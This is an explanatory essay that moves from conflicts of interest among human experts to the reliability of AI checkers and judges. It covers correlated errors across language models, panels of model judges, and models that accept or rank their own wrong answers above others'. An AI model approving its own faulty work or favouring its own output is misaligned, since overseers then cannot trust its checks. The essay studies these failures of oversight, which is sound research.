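Where a patient buys medicine has no bearing on what is wrong with their throat. So a doctor who leaves out the antibiotic because the patient will buy it elsewhere already knew, or at least suspected, that the patient didn't need it. Prescriptions fell by about five-sixths when doctors couldn't profit from them, and some of the remaining sixth may be honest error. A patient who plans to shop elsewhere might also seem less keen on medicine, but Currie and her colleagues compared other versions of the patient's story and concluded that the doctors' profit mattered far more than patients' demands.

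South Korea's ban on selling drugs reduced antibiotic prescribing for viral illnesses by only about a tenth, although on this evidence a ban should nearly eliminate the problem. The two studies are not directly comparable, since the Korean study tracked real patients through a national reform and the other used trained patients. But the same mistake can have different causes in different places, so a regulator can't safely assume that another country's explanation applies.

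The cause can also change. According to *Weighing patient attributes in antibiotic prescribing for upper respiratory tract infections*, a later study of doctors in Hubei province, pressure from patients has replaced doctors' financial incentives as the main cause of overprescribing in China. If that is right, a ban that would have worked well at the time of the Beijing visits would do much less now.

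Removing the profit motive may not lead doctors to the right treatment, even where it explains why they prescribe unnecessary drugs. According to the review of standardised patients, financial incentives seem to have less effect on whether doctors manage a case correctly than on whether they prescribe unnecessary drugs. A doctor who stops prescribing useless antibiotics can still fail to recognise a serious illness.

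### Which way the mistakes lean

A mechanic who is merely unskilled should sometimes replace too much and sometimes too little. One who wants money will mostly make mistakes that raise the bill, so the direction of the mistakes is a clue even when nobody can change the expert's pay.

Estate agents can do better by persuading a client to accept an early, low offer than by waiting for a higher one. An agent who keeps 1.5 percent of the price gains only 150 dollars if the house sells for an extra 10,000, which may not be worth two more weeks of viewings. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared houses that agents sold for clients with houses that agents owned themselves. The agents' own houses sold for 3.7 percent more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer, after adjusting for the features in the data. On a 300,000-dollar house, the difference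 in price is about 11,000 dollars.

Both differences are in the direction self-interest predicts. Agents who honestly misjudged the market would presumably misjudge it for their own houses too. If Levitt and Syverson are right, more training would not help, because the agents already know how to get a better price. The remedy would be to change how agents are paid, for example by giving them a bigger share of anything above an agreed price, or to have someone with no commission at stake advise the owner on offers.

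But agents may own better houses, in ways that a list of bedrooms and bathrooms doesn't capture. In *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018) used the wording of property listings to account for such differences, and the extra price for agent-owned houses disappeared. This suggests that agents may not have been short-changing their clients on price, in which case changing their commissions would fix very little.

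Looking only at the direction of errors can also mislead. The Canadian advisers strongly tended to recommend expensive funds, and anyone who looked only at clients' accounts would have blamed commissions. One innocent explanation is that people who believe in active management are more likely to become advisers. Another, which also applies to mechanics and doctors, is that an honest expert who is unsure of the diagnosis may have good reason to choose the bigger treatment.

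### Experts who can't be sure

The standard pricing model assumes that an expert who examines the customer learns what the problem is, but real examinations are less reliable. Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty and Insurance Coverage in Credence Goods Markets*, cite a field experiment by Schneider in which about 80 percent of car mechanics failed to identify all three defects he had planted in a car. In their version of the model, the expert receives a signal about the problem that is only sometimes correct.

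The earlier pricing example, in which the big treatment costs 6, the small one costs 2 and half the customers have each problem, shows what this does. Suppose also that a working car is worth 10 to its owner and that nobody gets a second attempt. If the mechanic follows the diagnosis, the average cost per customer, counting the loss when a repair fails, is

average cost = 4 + 5 × share of diagnoses that are wrong.

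The 4 is the average cost of treatment, since half the diagnoses are of a big problem and half are of a small one. The 5 is half of 10, because half the customers have a big problem and each of them who wrongly gets the small treatment loses 10.

A perfect mechanic therefore costs 4 per customer, and one who is wrong 30 percent of the time costs 5.5. At 40 percent the cost is 6, the same as selling everyone the big repair without a diagnosis. A mechanic who is wrong more often than that serves customers best by ignoring the diagnosis and always selling the big repair. A greedy mechanic does the same when the big repair has the higher margin. Selling everyone the big repair therefore doesn't prove greed, and a regulator who forced the error-prone mechanic to follow the diagnosis would make customers worse off.

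Separating diagnosis from treatment changes the margins, but the formula doesn't include them. If the mechanic who is wrong 30 percent of the time gets a flat fee to diagnose and another garage does the repair, 15 out of 100 customers still get the big treatment for a small problem, and another 15 still drive away with a big problem unfixed. The flat fee removes any reason to lie, but these 30 misdiagnoses were honest mistakes. Only a more accurate diagnosis would help, whether from training, better instruments or a second examiner who makes different mistakes.

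Balafoutas and colleagues varied the accuracy of experts' signals in a laboratory market with 576 participants. The signal was always right in some groups and right 70 percent of the time in others. With the weaker signal, customers received the appropriate treatment less often and were less willing to enter the market. In other groups, experts could pay for a more precise signal, and they spent less on precision when insurance covered the customer's bill. So what looks like weak skill can partly be a choice to spend less on precision.

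Liu, Rasch and colleagues (2025), in *The role of diagnostic ability in markets for expert services*, model a market in which some experts always diagnose correctly, others don't, and customers can't tell which are which. In the standard model, equal margins were enough to make experts honest and efficient, but here they don't guarantee a good outcome. A weak expert may follow a diagnosis that would be better ignored. All experts, including the good ones, may also end up selling everyone the same treatment. In that case, slightly better training for the weak experts has no effect, because nobody acts on the diagnosis. Liu and colleagues find that certificates revealing an expert's ability never reduce efficiency in their market and sometimes increase it.

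Self-interest can also keep experts from diagnosing more accurately, even when nobody is cheating on the treatment. Erlei and Meub (2024), in *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets*, ran an online experiment in which weaker experts diagnosed correctly 50 percent of the time and stronger ones 75 percent. Both could rent a computer aid that raised their accuracy to as much as 90 percent. When experts could build a reputation with returning customers, the stronger ones were much less likely to rent the aid, apparently because working without it made them look skilled. Banning diagnosticians from selling treatment wouldn't obviously change this, since those who sell only diagnoses have, if anything, more reason to look skilled.

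### When an interest changes what an expert believes

Self-interest can also cause honest error. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein describe experiments in which pairs of people read the same file about a lawsuit over a road accident. One played the injured plaintiff and the other the defendant, and they tried to agree on a settlement. Each also guessed privately what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. The plaintiffs guessed higher than the defendants, even though a biased guess could only cost them money. Babcock and Loewenstein call this a self-serving bias.

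Among pairs who learned their roles before reading the file, 28 percent failed to settle, compared with 6 percent of those who learned them afterwards. The second group's guesses were also closer together. The role seems to have affected how participants read the evidence, and someone who has already read it can't easily be biased in the same way.

Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman make a similar argument about company auditors in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006). In their view, most auditors who approve bad accounts are biased without noticing it, rather than deliberately selling a false opinion. Accounting leaves room for judgment, the client pays the fee, and over the years the auditor comes to see doubtful figures the client's way. Fines and prison may deter an auditor who is thinking of lying, but they do little about a bias the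 auditor doesn't notice. The practical conclusion is to remove the conflict of interest, even when everyone involved is sincere.

This weakens the evidence from experts' own portfolios. Someone whose bonus depends on rising house prices may come to believe in them and buy a second home. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are consistent with bad incentives distorting the staff's beliefs, and that their tests can't identify the cause. The Canadian evidence is better on this point. Some advisers had been clients first, and they already favoured the same kinds of funds then. Their return-chasing, fees and lack of diversification also showed no clear trend over their first ten years as advisers. So these advisers probably didn't learn their mistakes from commissions, though commissions may have helped people with such beliefs make a living.

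Removing the profit from a single visit has the opposite weakness. It exposes a doctor who knows the drug is useless, but a doctor whom years of profit have convinced that the drug works will still prescribe it. This could explain some of the 14 percent in the Chinese study and some of the Korean prescribing that continued after the ban. In Gujarat, by contrast, a sincere belief that the factories were clean can hardly explain why the same audit firms reported more pollution under the new system.

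### Changing one thing at a time

An experiment can separate self-interest from honest error by changing the payoff while holding competence fixed, and then changing competence while holding the payoff fixed. The Beijing visits come close to the first test, because the profit disappeared while the patients' symptoms and the doctors' training stayed the same. The laboratory market of Balafoutas and colleagues provides the second, with signals that were right either 100 or 70 percent of the time under the same prices. If errors fall when the payoff changes, the expert was responding to self-interest, but if they fall only when the signal improves, the expert couldn't see the answer. To detect sincere bias as well, the experimenter has to vary whether the expert learns of the payoff before or after seeing the evidence.

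Many comparisons of AI checkers don't meet this standard. If another developer's model reviews a model's work instead of the model reviewing it itself, both the reviewer's knowledge and its relation to the author change, so either could explain a better result. A cleaner test would change only what the model is rewarded for, or only what it knows. Researchers who study AI have an advantage over those who study doctors, because they can start both halves of the experiment from exact copies of the same model.

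## How often do AI proposers and AI checkers make the same mistakes?

Language models make the same mistakes much more often than they would if their errors were independent, even when different companies built them. Similar training probably explains part of this. But programs written by people who have never met also tend to fail on the same inputs, for reasons software engineers worked out in the 1980s.

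### Why separately written programs fail together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting each other, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, any two versions fail together on one input in a million. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. Swedish State Railways also used two to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red when the programs disagreed.

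Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that the failures won't be independent even if the teams are. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the argument. Some tasks are harder than others, so let θ be the chance that a program from a randomly chosen team fails on a particular task. Two teams that work separately both fail on that task with probability θ². Averaging over all tasks gives

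chance that both fail = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

E is the average over tasks, so E[θ]² is the rate of joint failures that independence predicts. Var(θ), the variance, measures how much difficulty differs from task to task. It is zero only if every task is equally hard, and otherwise it raises joint failures above that rate.

Suppose two versions of a program each fail 1 percent of the time on 90 percent of tasks and half the time on the other 10 percent. Each version then fails on 5.9 percent of tasks overall. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.35 percent of tasks, but both actually fail on 2.5 percent, about seven times as many. When the first version fails, the task is usually a hard one, so the second version also fails 43 percent of the time.

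A checker can do much worse on a proposer's errors than it did in tests, partly because both may fail on the same hard tasks. Suppose 10 percent of tasks are hard, and the checker misses half of the errors on those and 1 percent of the errors on the rest. A tester who plants one error in every task will measure a miss rate of 5.9 percent. But if a proposer makes about 85 percent of its errors on the hard tasks, the checker will miss about 43 percent of that proposer's errors.

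Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They used 27 programs that students at two American universities wrote from one specification. The programs read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They ran each program on a million inputs. Six programs never failed and the rest rarely did, but at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Given the programs' individual failure rates, only about 126 such inputs would be expected if failures were independent. Students at both universities had made the same errors. Four of the 27 programs, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Littlewood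 and colleagues report that a majority vote among three of these programs was still, on average, about ten times as reliable as a single program, although some trios did worse than some single programs.

Teams that use different methods can do better than independence. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods, each of which may have its own hard tasks. The variance then becomes a covariance, which measures whether the tasks that are hard for method A are also hard for method B:

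chance that both fail = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is negative if each method tends to do well where the other does badly. In the example above, suppose method B has trouble with a different 10 percent of tasks. Each version still fails on 5.9 percent of tasks, but both fail on only 0.11 percent, about a third of the rate expected if their failures were independent. A checker that is less accurate overall can therefore be the better choice if it does well on the tasks the proposer tends to get wrong.

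### Checking the same work again

Running one checker several times catches fewer errors than its average miss rate would imply. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models a system that releases an answer only if the checker accepts it k times in a row. Let α be the chance that the checker passes a particular error. That error survives k checks with probability αᵏ, so the share of all errors that survive is E[αᵏ]. If some errors are easier to miss than others, this share is larger than (E[α])ᵏ, the share expected if the checks were independent.

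Suppose that out of 100 errors, 10 always get past the checker and each of the other 90 gets past it one time in nine. After the first check, 20 errors remain. About 11 remain after the second and 10 after the third, and those 10 will get past any number of further checks. If the misses were independent, 4 errors would remain after the second check and fewer than 1 after the third. More errors remain because each check removes the ones that are easy to catch, leaving harder ones for later checks.

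In Han's example, half of the answers are wrong before checking, and the checker passes 30 percent of errors on average. If its repeated verdicts on the same error are moderately correlated, 4.7 percent of the answers that pass five checks are wrong, compared with 0.24 percent if the checks were independent. After ten checks, 1.8 percent are wrong, compared with 0.0006 percent. These figures are calculated, and how soon further checks stop helping in practice depends on how a real checker's misses are distributed across errors.

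Han also shows that false alarms can make extra checks harmful. If the example above included 900 good answers along with the 100 errors, and each check wrongly rejected 10 percent of the good answers at random, then 1.5 percent of the surviving answers would be wrong after two checks and 3.1 percent after ten. The share would rise because the additional checks would reject more than half of the remaining good answers but hardly any of the remaining errors.

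### How similar are different models' errors?

N-version programming, which means writing several versions of the same program, used to be expensive and was mostly limited to safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that interest has revived now that language models can write extra versions cheaply. The extra versions improve reliability less when the models make the same mistakes.

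Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60 percent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. On the other, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the models agreed 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 12.7 percent for random choice.

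Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often with each other, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. A Google model and one from the software company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them.

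Shared training may not explain all of the agreement above chance. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two unrelated test-takers would agree more often than random choice predicts. If the answer key contains a mistake, accurate models that agree on the true answer will be marked as sharing an error. This could partly explain why accurate models agree more. However, Kim and colleagues saw a similar pattern when 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, a task with no list of tempting wrong options.

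Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. It builds on an existing score for how often two models succeed and fail on the same questions:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. If they match on 91 percent instead, the score is 0.5, halfway between independence and complete agreement. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for which wrong answers the models tend to give and how confident they are. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly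 more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the trend.

Both studies used models from early 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since. If the trend has continued, users who switch to better models may see fewer errors, but a second model may miss a larger share of them.

### Nine judges and two votes

A panel of models is an obvious remedy for one model's blind spots, but overlapping errors reduce its value. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the loss with a formula from survey sampling:

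effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. The result is the number of independent judges whose average vote would be as steady as the panel's.

Kohli had nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

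The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single judge 71.8 percent. On two other sets of sentence questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli estimates that a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent on the first set. Weighting votes by each judge's accuracy, or using a standard statistical method to estimate which judges were reliable, closed at most 11 percent of such gaps.

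Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it might seem. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Every judge was wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item.

Choosing judges from different families lowered the correlation only slightly, from about 0.44 within a family to 0.39 across families. The most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Having the judges reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Removing Gemini from the panel made the majority vote slightly more accurate, which can happen because a judge that repeats the others' errors helps outvote the judges that are right.

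Someone without the right answers couldn't have known which judge was best, though. The panel did beat the average judge, which was right 67.5 percent of the time, so using a panel gives some protection against choosing a poor judge. The "right answer" to an ambiguous sentence pair is just what most annotators chose, and the models may have had good reasons to agree on something else. But this doesn't seem to explain the result, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80 percent of annotators agreed.

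*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a more encouraging case, in which AI judges checked labels for online shopping. Its 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they beat every individual judge. Model family also mattered more, with a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Some of the judges apparently used the same model with a different prompt, which would raise the correlation within a family. The benefit of adding another family seems to depend on the task, so correlation is best measured on the work the panel will check.

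### Do checkers from another family catch more?

If a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself, it misses the errors it shares with the proposer. Kim and colleagues illustrate this by using one model's answers as the answer key for marking other models. This method gives weaker models credit for errors they share with the judge, and marks stronger models down when they are right about something the judge gets wrong.

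Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions without an answer key. Each judge tended to give higher marks to models whose errors resembled its own. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67 percent of a large Llama model's. Yet when the same questions were multiple-choice, the Llama model got 51 percent right and the small Qwen model 41 percent.

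More accurate models tend to be more similar to a good judge, so some of this preference could be deserved. Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy and still found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks the judge gave it. They point out that this doesn't prove similarity raises the marks. Testing that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

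Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared models checking their own answers, answers from their own family and answers from other families. They used 37 models and nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to science questions. Their main measure is the gain from checking:

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right.

Suppose a proposer is right 60 percent of the time, and the checker accepts 90 percent of its right answers and 50 percent of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 54 right ones and 20 wrong ones, so 73 percent of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 13 percentage points over the proposer alone. A checker that accepts everything has a miss rate of 100 percent and a gain of zero.

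On average, models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model from another family check them. Lu and colleagues also found that the more similar the text of two models' solutions was, the more wrong answers the checker accepted, even when the two models came from different families. Similar text may partly reflect a shared style, but log-likelihood, which measures how predictable one model's solutions are to another, showed the same pattern.

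Training models to reason made self-checking less useful. The training raised the accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 35.4 percentage points, but they accepted more of their own wrong answers while becoming better at checking other families' answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work as they solve a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 or 2 percent for two older families. If the models do check as they go, a separate self-check is a second check by the same checker, and the only errors left for it to catch are those the first check missed, as in Han's model.

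The gains from checking were larger in mathematics and logic than in factual subjects. Checking a finished Sudoku is much easier than solving one, but a model that lacks a fact usually can't check it either. A second model checking factual work therefore needs information that the first one lacks.

Lu and colleagues counted the versions of a model before and after this additional training as separate families, so some of the "other families" were closely related models and the comparison isn't strictly between developers.

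### Is the second model different or just better?

The invented miss rates below show why replacing one checker with another can't reveal whether the new one is different or just better.

| Who checks | If model B is simply the better checker | If each model is blind to its own kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| A checks A's errors | 60% missed | 60% missed |
| B checks A's errors | 30% missed | 30% missed |
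| A checks B's errors | 60% missed | 30% missed |
| B checks B's errors | 30% missed | 60% missed |

In both cases, switching the checker from A to B halves the number of A's errors that get through. The cases differ only when the models also check B's errors. If B is simply the better checker, it should check its own work too, but if the problem is shared blind spots, A should check it.

In Song's study, one review by Claude plus one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did better than two by Claude. But GPT-5.4 may have helped mainly by being a better reviewer. On the 29 documents with complete data, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52 percent of the planted errors and the mixed pair found 57 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. A cheaper Gemini model, also from another developer, did no better than Claude reviewing in a fresh context.

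Other results suggest a real difference between the models. Two Claude reviews shared about 52 percent of their findings, while a Claude review and one by another model shared between 37 and 46 percent. Claude also had the highest overall score on code, but every reviewer from another developer scored higher than it on written tutorials. A reviewer that was better in general should have scored highest on both. Song didn't test these differences for statistical significance.

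The data also have serious problems, most of which Song discloses:

- Claude's original review output no longer exists. Song excluded one run because 92 percent of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files, and couldn't verify the rest.
- Claude's performance varied widely, with 56 of the 150 errors found in one run and 37 and 29 in the other two. The headline comparison uses the first run, and its mixed pair was among the better-scoring combinations.
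- An automatic program decided whether a review had found an error. It could credit a comment for naming the right line even if the comment described a different problem.
- That program compared keywords with descriptions in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English. It may therefore have undercounted Claude's findings.
- GPT-5.4 could read files in the folder where it was running, and Song has no record of which folder that was. None of its findings mentions the answer files.

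A further limitation is that Claude planted the errors on purpose in separate sessions, according to Song's logs. The results show whether Claude can find deliberate errors, but a blind spot concerns errors that a model makes without noticing. Han therefore argues that researchers should measure a checker on the proposer's own errors.

### Leniency and shared blind spots

A high miss rate doesn't by itself show that a checker shares the proposer's blind spots, because the checker may simply be lenient. If a checker approves 90 percent of both correct and incorrect work, it will miss 90 percent of errors, whether they come from the proposer or anyone else. Replacing it with an equally lenient model from another family wouldn't catch more errors. Stricter instructions might, but they would also cause more false alarms.

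In a study of medical images by Jin and colleagues, the models were lenient checkers. They accepted most of their own wrong answers and usually missed errors more often than they raised false alarms. Many of their approvals also depended little on the evidence. When Jin and colleagues replaced the image with a similar one, the models kept 66.4 percent of their wrong approvals and 70.4 percent of their correct ones.

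To look for shared blind spots, Jin and colleagues ran a larger version of the comparison in the table. All six models judged wrong answers from all six, without being told who had written each answer. After adjusting for some checkers being more lenient and some proposers' errors being easier to accept, they found that all six models were still more likely to accept their own errors. The odds of acceptance were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high as for another model's errors. A checker that would accept half of another model's comparable errors would therefore accept between 70 and 90 percent of its own.

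General ability can't explain this result, because a better checker should catch more of every model's errors. The six models were fairly small and the questions were all medical, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the strongest models or to other kinds of work. The direction of the effect matches what Lu and colleagues found across a wider range of tasks.

Hiding the proposed answer didn't stop the models from repeating their mistakes. When they answered the question again without seeing their first answer, they made the same error or gave a compatible answer in 79.0 percent of cases.

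Giving the same model a different task worked somewhat better. When a model's second answer disagreed with its first, Jin and colleagues had it identify a visible detail that would distinguish the two, such as which side of the body a shadow was on. A new session then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. This procedure withdrew 2,809 wrong approvals (23.9 percent of them) and 1,064 correct ones (12.1 percent). As Littlewood and Miller's model suggests, a different method can help even when the same AI model carries it out, but most of the wrong approvals remained.

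## When a model approves its own bad work, is it partial or unable to see the fault?

In *Verification Mirage*, all six models were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. They may have favoured their own work or been unable to detect its faults. Researchers use the term "self-preference" for a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others. A judge can also choose its own answer for more ordinary reasons than the favouritism this term suggests.

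### Why a judge might prefer its own answer

In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported, from tests on news summaries, that language models recognise and favour their own writing. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the models had some ability to tell their own text from text by other models or people, and this ability was associated with the preference. If recognition causes the preference, this is real favouritism, because the model is judging the text by who wrote it rather than by its quality.

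Other tests have found that models are poor at recognising their own writing. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models whether they had written a given text. Most models rarely said yes, and most scored below the 90 percent baseline. When they had to pick the author from a list of ten models, they did about as well as guessing. A model might favour its own text without recognising it, so these results don't rule out self-preference, but they make recognition a less convincing explanation for it.

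A good model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, checked for this with a panel of three outside models:

measured bias = how often the judge prefers its own answer − how often the panel prefers it.

When Qwen2.5-72B compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B, it preferred its own 52.3 percent of the time. Llama preferred Qwen's answers 50.0 percent of the time, and the panel preferred them 54.5 percent of the time. If the panel was right, Qwen slightly undervalued its own work, even though it looks biased when compared only with Llama. The panel is only a rough guide, since it agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons.

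A model could also prefer its own answers because their wording is familiar. Koki Wataoka and colleagues proposed in 2024 that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text they can easily predict, which usually includes their own writing. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same style, the measured bias of the small model Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points. But rewriting also makes it harder for a judge to recognise its own work, so either familiarity or favouritism could explain the drop.

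Finally, the judge may be unable to tell which answer is better, and this alone can produce a high measured bias. Suppose a small model's answers deserve to win 10 percent of the time, but it picks at random because it can't judge them. It will choose its own answer half the time and show a bias of 40 points without favouring either answer. The smallest Qwen model that Chen, Wang and colleagues tested had a measured bias of 41.7 points, while a version 28 times as large had 2.1, so the small model's score may not reflect self-preference.

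There is some direct evidence of favouritism, though it concerns names rather than work. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to prefer the name of whichever model they identified as at the time. It acknowledges that they may just have been playing the role the prompt gave them.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control that separates favouritism from an inability to judge hard questions. It works like this:

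1. Find a question on which the judge's own answer was wrong, or clearly worse than another model's answer.
2. Show the judge both answers and record the probability that it votes for its own.
3. Replace the judge's answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same question, keep the better answer as it was, and record the probability that the judge votes for the replacement.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

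The question is as hard as before, but the judge's own answer is no longer one of the choices. If the judge picked its own answer only because the question was hard, it should pick the replacement about as often.

Both outcomes appear on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers 35.5 percent of its vote and other models' wrong answers 35.2 percent, so almost no preference remained. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62.0 percent and other models' 42.7 percent, so a 19.3-point preference remained after controlling for hard questions.

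Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies in this way and reported an average fall in measured self-preference of 89.6 percent. The abstract and introduction describe this figure differently, but in the results it is the average across 50 combinations of model and dataset, excluding the news summaries. Some models ended up preferring other models' wrong answers to their own. These cases count as falls of more than 100 percent and offset smaller falls elsewhere, so the figure isn't the share of votes that came from confusion. Statistically significant self-preference remained in about half of the combinations.

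The 2024 claim holds up poorly on the news summaries it was based on. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own inferior summaries about half the time, but for other models' inferior summaries roughly 20 percentage points more often. This result is less certain because Roytburg and colleagues used GPT-5, from the same developer as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, to decide which summaries were inferior.

The preference that remains after the control may not be favouritism. A judge that chose option B in an exam presumably still leans towards B when it reads the answers again, and may find another model's wrong choice of C less convincing. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and the results were similar, though noisier. Familiar wording could still be the cause, because two models will usually phrase the same wrong answer differently.

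For anyone using Qwen2.5-72B as a checker, the 42.7 percent may matter more than the 19.3 points. If another model wrote the answers, Qwen would no longer be giving extra votes to its own errors, but it would still give a large share of its votes to the other model's errors.

### The same answer before different judges

The models in that study are now old. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight newer ones, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each answered 620 questions from practising doctors and then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. Their measure compares the rankings of a single answer:

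places gained = average rank from the other judges − rank from the judge that wrote it.

Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. For example, if seven judges ranked an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it second, the bias would be two places. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

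Better output can't explain this, because all the judges ranked the same answers. Poor judgment might explain some of it. A judge that ranked at random would put its own answers in the middle of the list on average, which would look like favouritism if they belonged at the bottom, where the other judges placed the Qwen models' answers. But random ranking wouldn't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol put its own answers at about 1.7 on average, because the other judges already put them near the middle, at about 4.7.

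The measure can't separate favouritism from taste. A model that values detailed citations will write an answer full of them and then rank that answer highly for the same reason. Showing judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the average bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same 200 questions. If judges were favouring their own models, the bias should have increased. Ansari and colleagues therefore suspect that judges respond to the answers' style, formatting or reasoning habits. Their physician review is incomplete, so it isn't known whether GPT-5.6 Sol overrated its own answers or the other judges underrated them.

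### Does it matter who the judge thinks wrote it?

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the models' own wording from the comparison. They gave ten models a list of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, style, character or setting, and had each model pick the 20 it considered most useful for a story, which was never written. The ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence, without knowing which model had made each one.

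Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that, in simplified form, treats each score as a sum:

score = judge's generosity + quality of the selector's choices + bonus for the judge's own selection.

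The estimated bonus that judges gave their own selections was 0.18 points with all ten judges, but only 0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly everything one of two adjacent scores. An analysis that kept all ten judges but let the bonus differ between them also found no significant preference on average. The bonus varied a lot between judges, so some may have favoured their own selections while others marked them down.

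The models' tastes were distinct enough that a simple program could identify which model had made a selection 50.7 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Yet once Chae and colleagues accounted for quality, the judges didn't, on average, favour selections that matched their own taste. This suggests that wording and format may explain more of the bias in the medical rankings than a shared idea of what is good, although choosing story elements is very different from answering a doctor's question.

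In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told each judge who had supposedly made the selection. They paired one of the judge's own selections with one by another model that the judge had scored about equally when blind. They labeled each as "your own selection" in some runs and as the work of "another language model" in others, so half the labels were false. The "own" label raised a selection's score by 0.43 points, whoever had made it. Most judges raised scores for work labeled as their own and lowered them for work labeled as another model's, but GPT-5.5 only lowered scores and Claude Opus 4.7 only raised them.

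This is the clearest sign of partiality in any of these studies, because the judge scored identical work differently depending on who it was told had written it. But the true author made no significant difference, and the "own" label didn't always help. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, that label raised the overall score by 0.20 points out of ten but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

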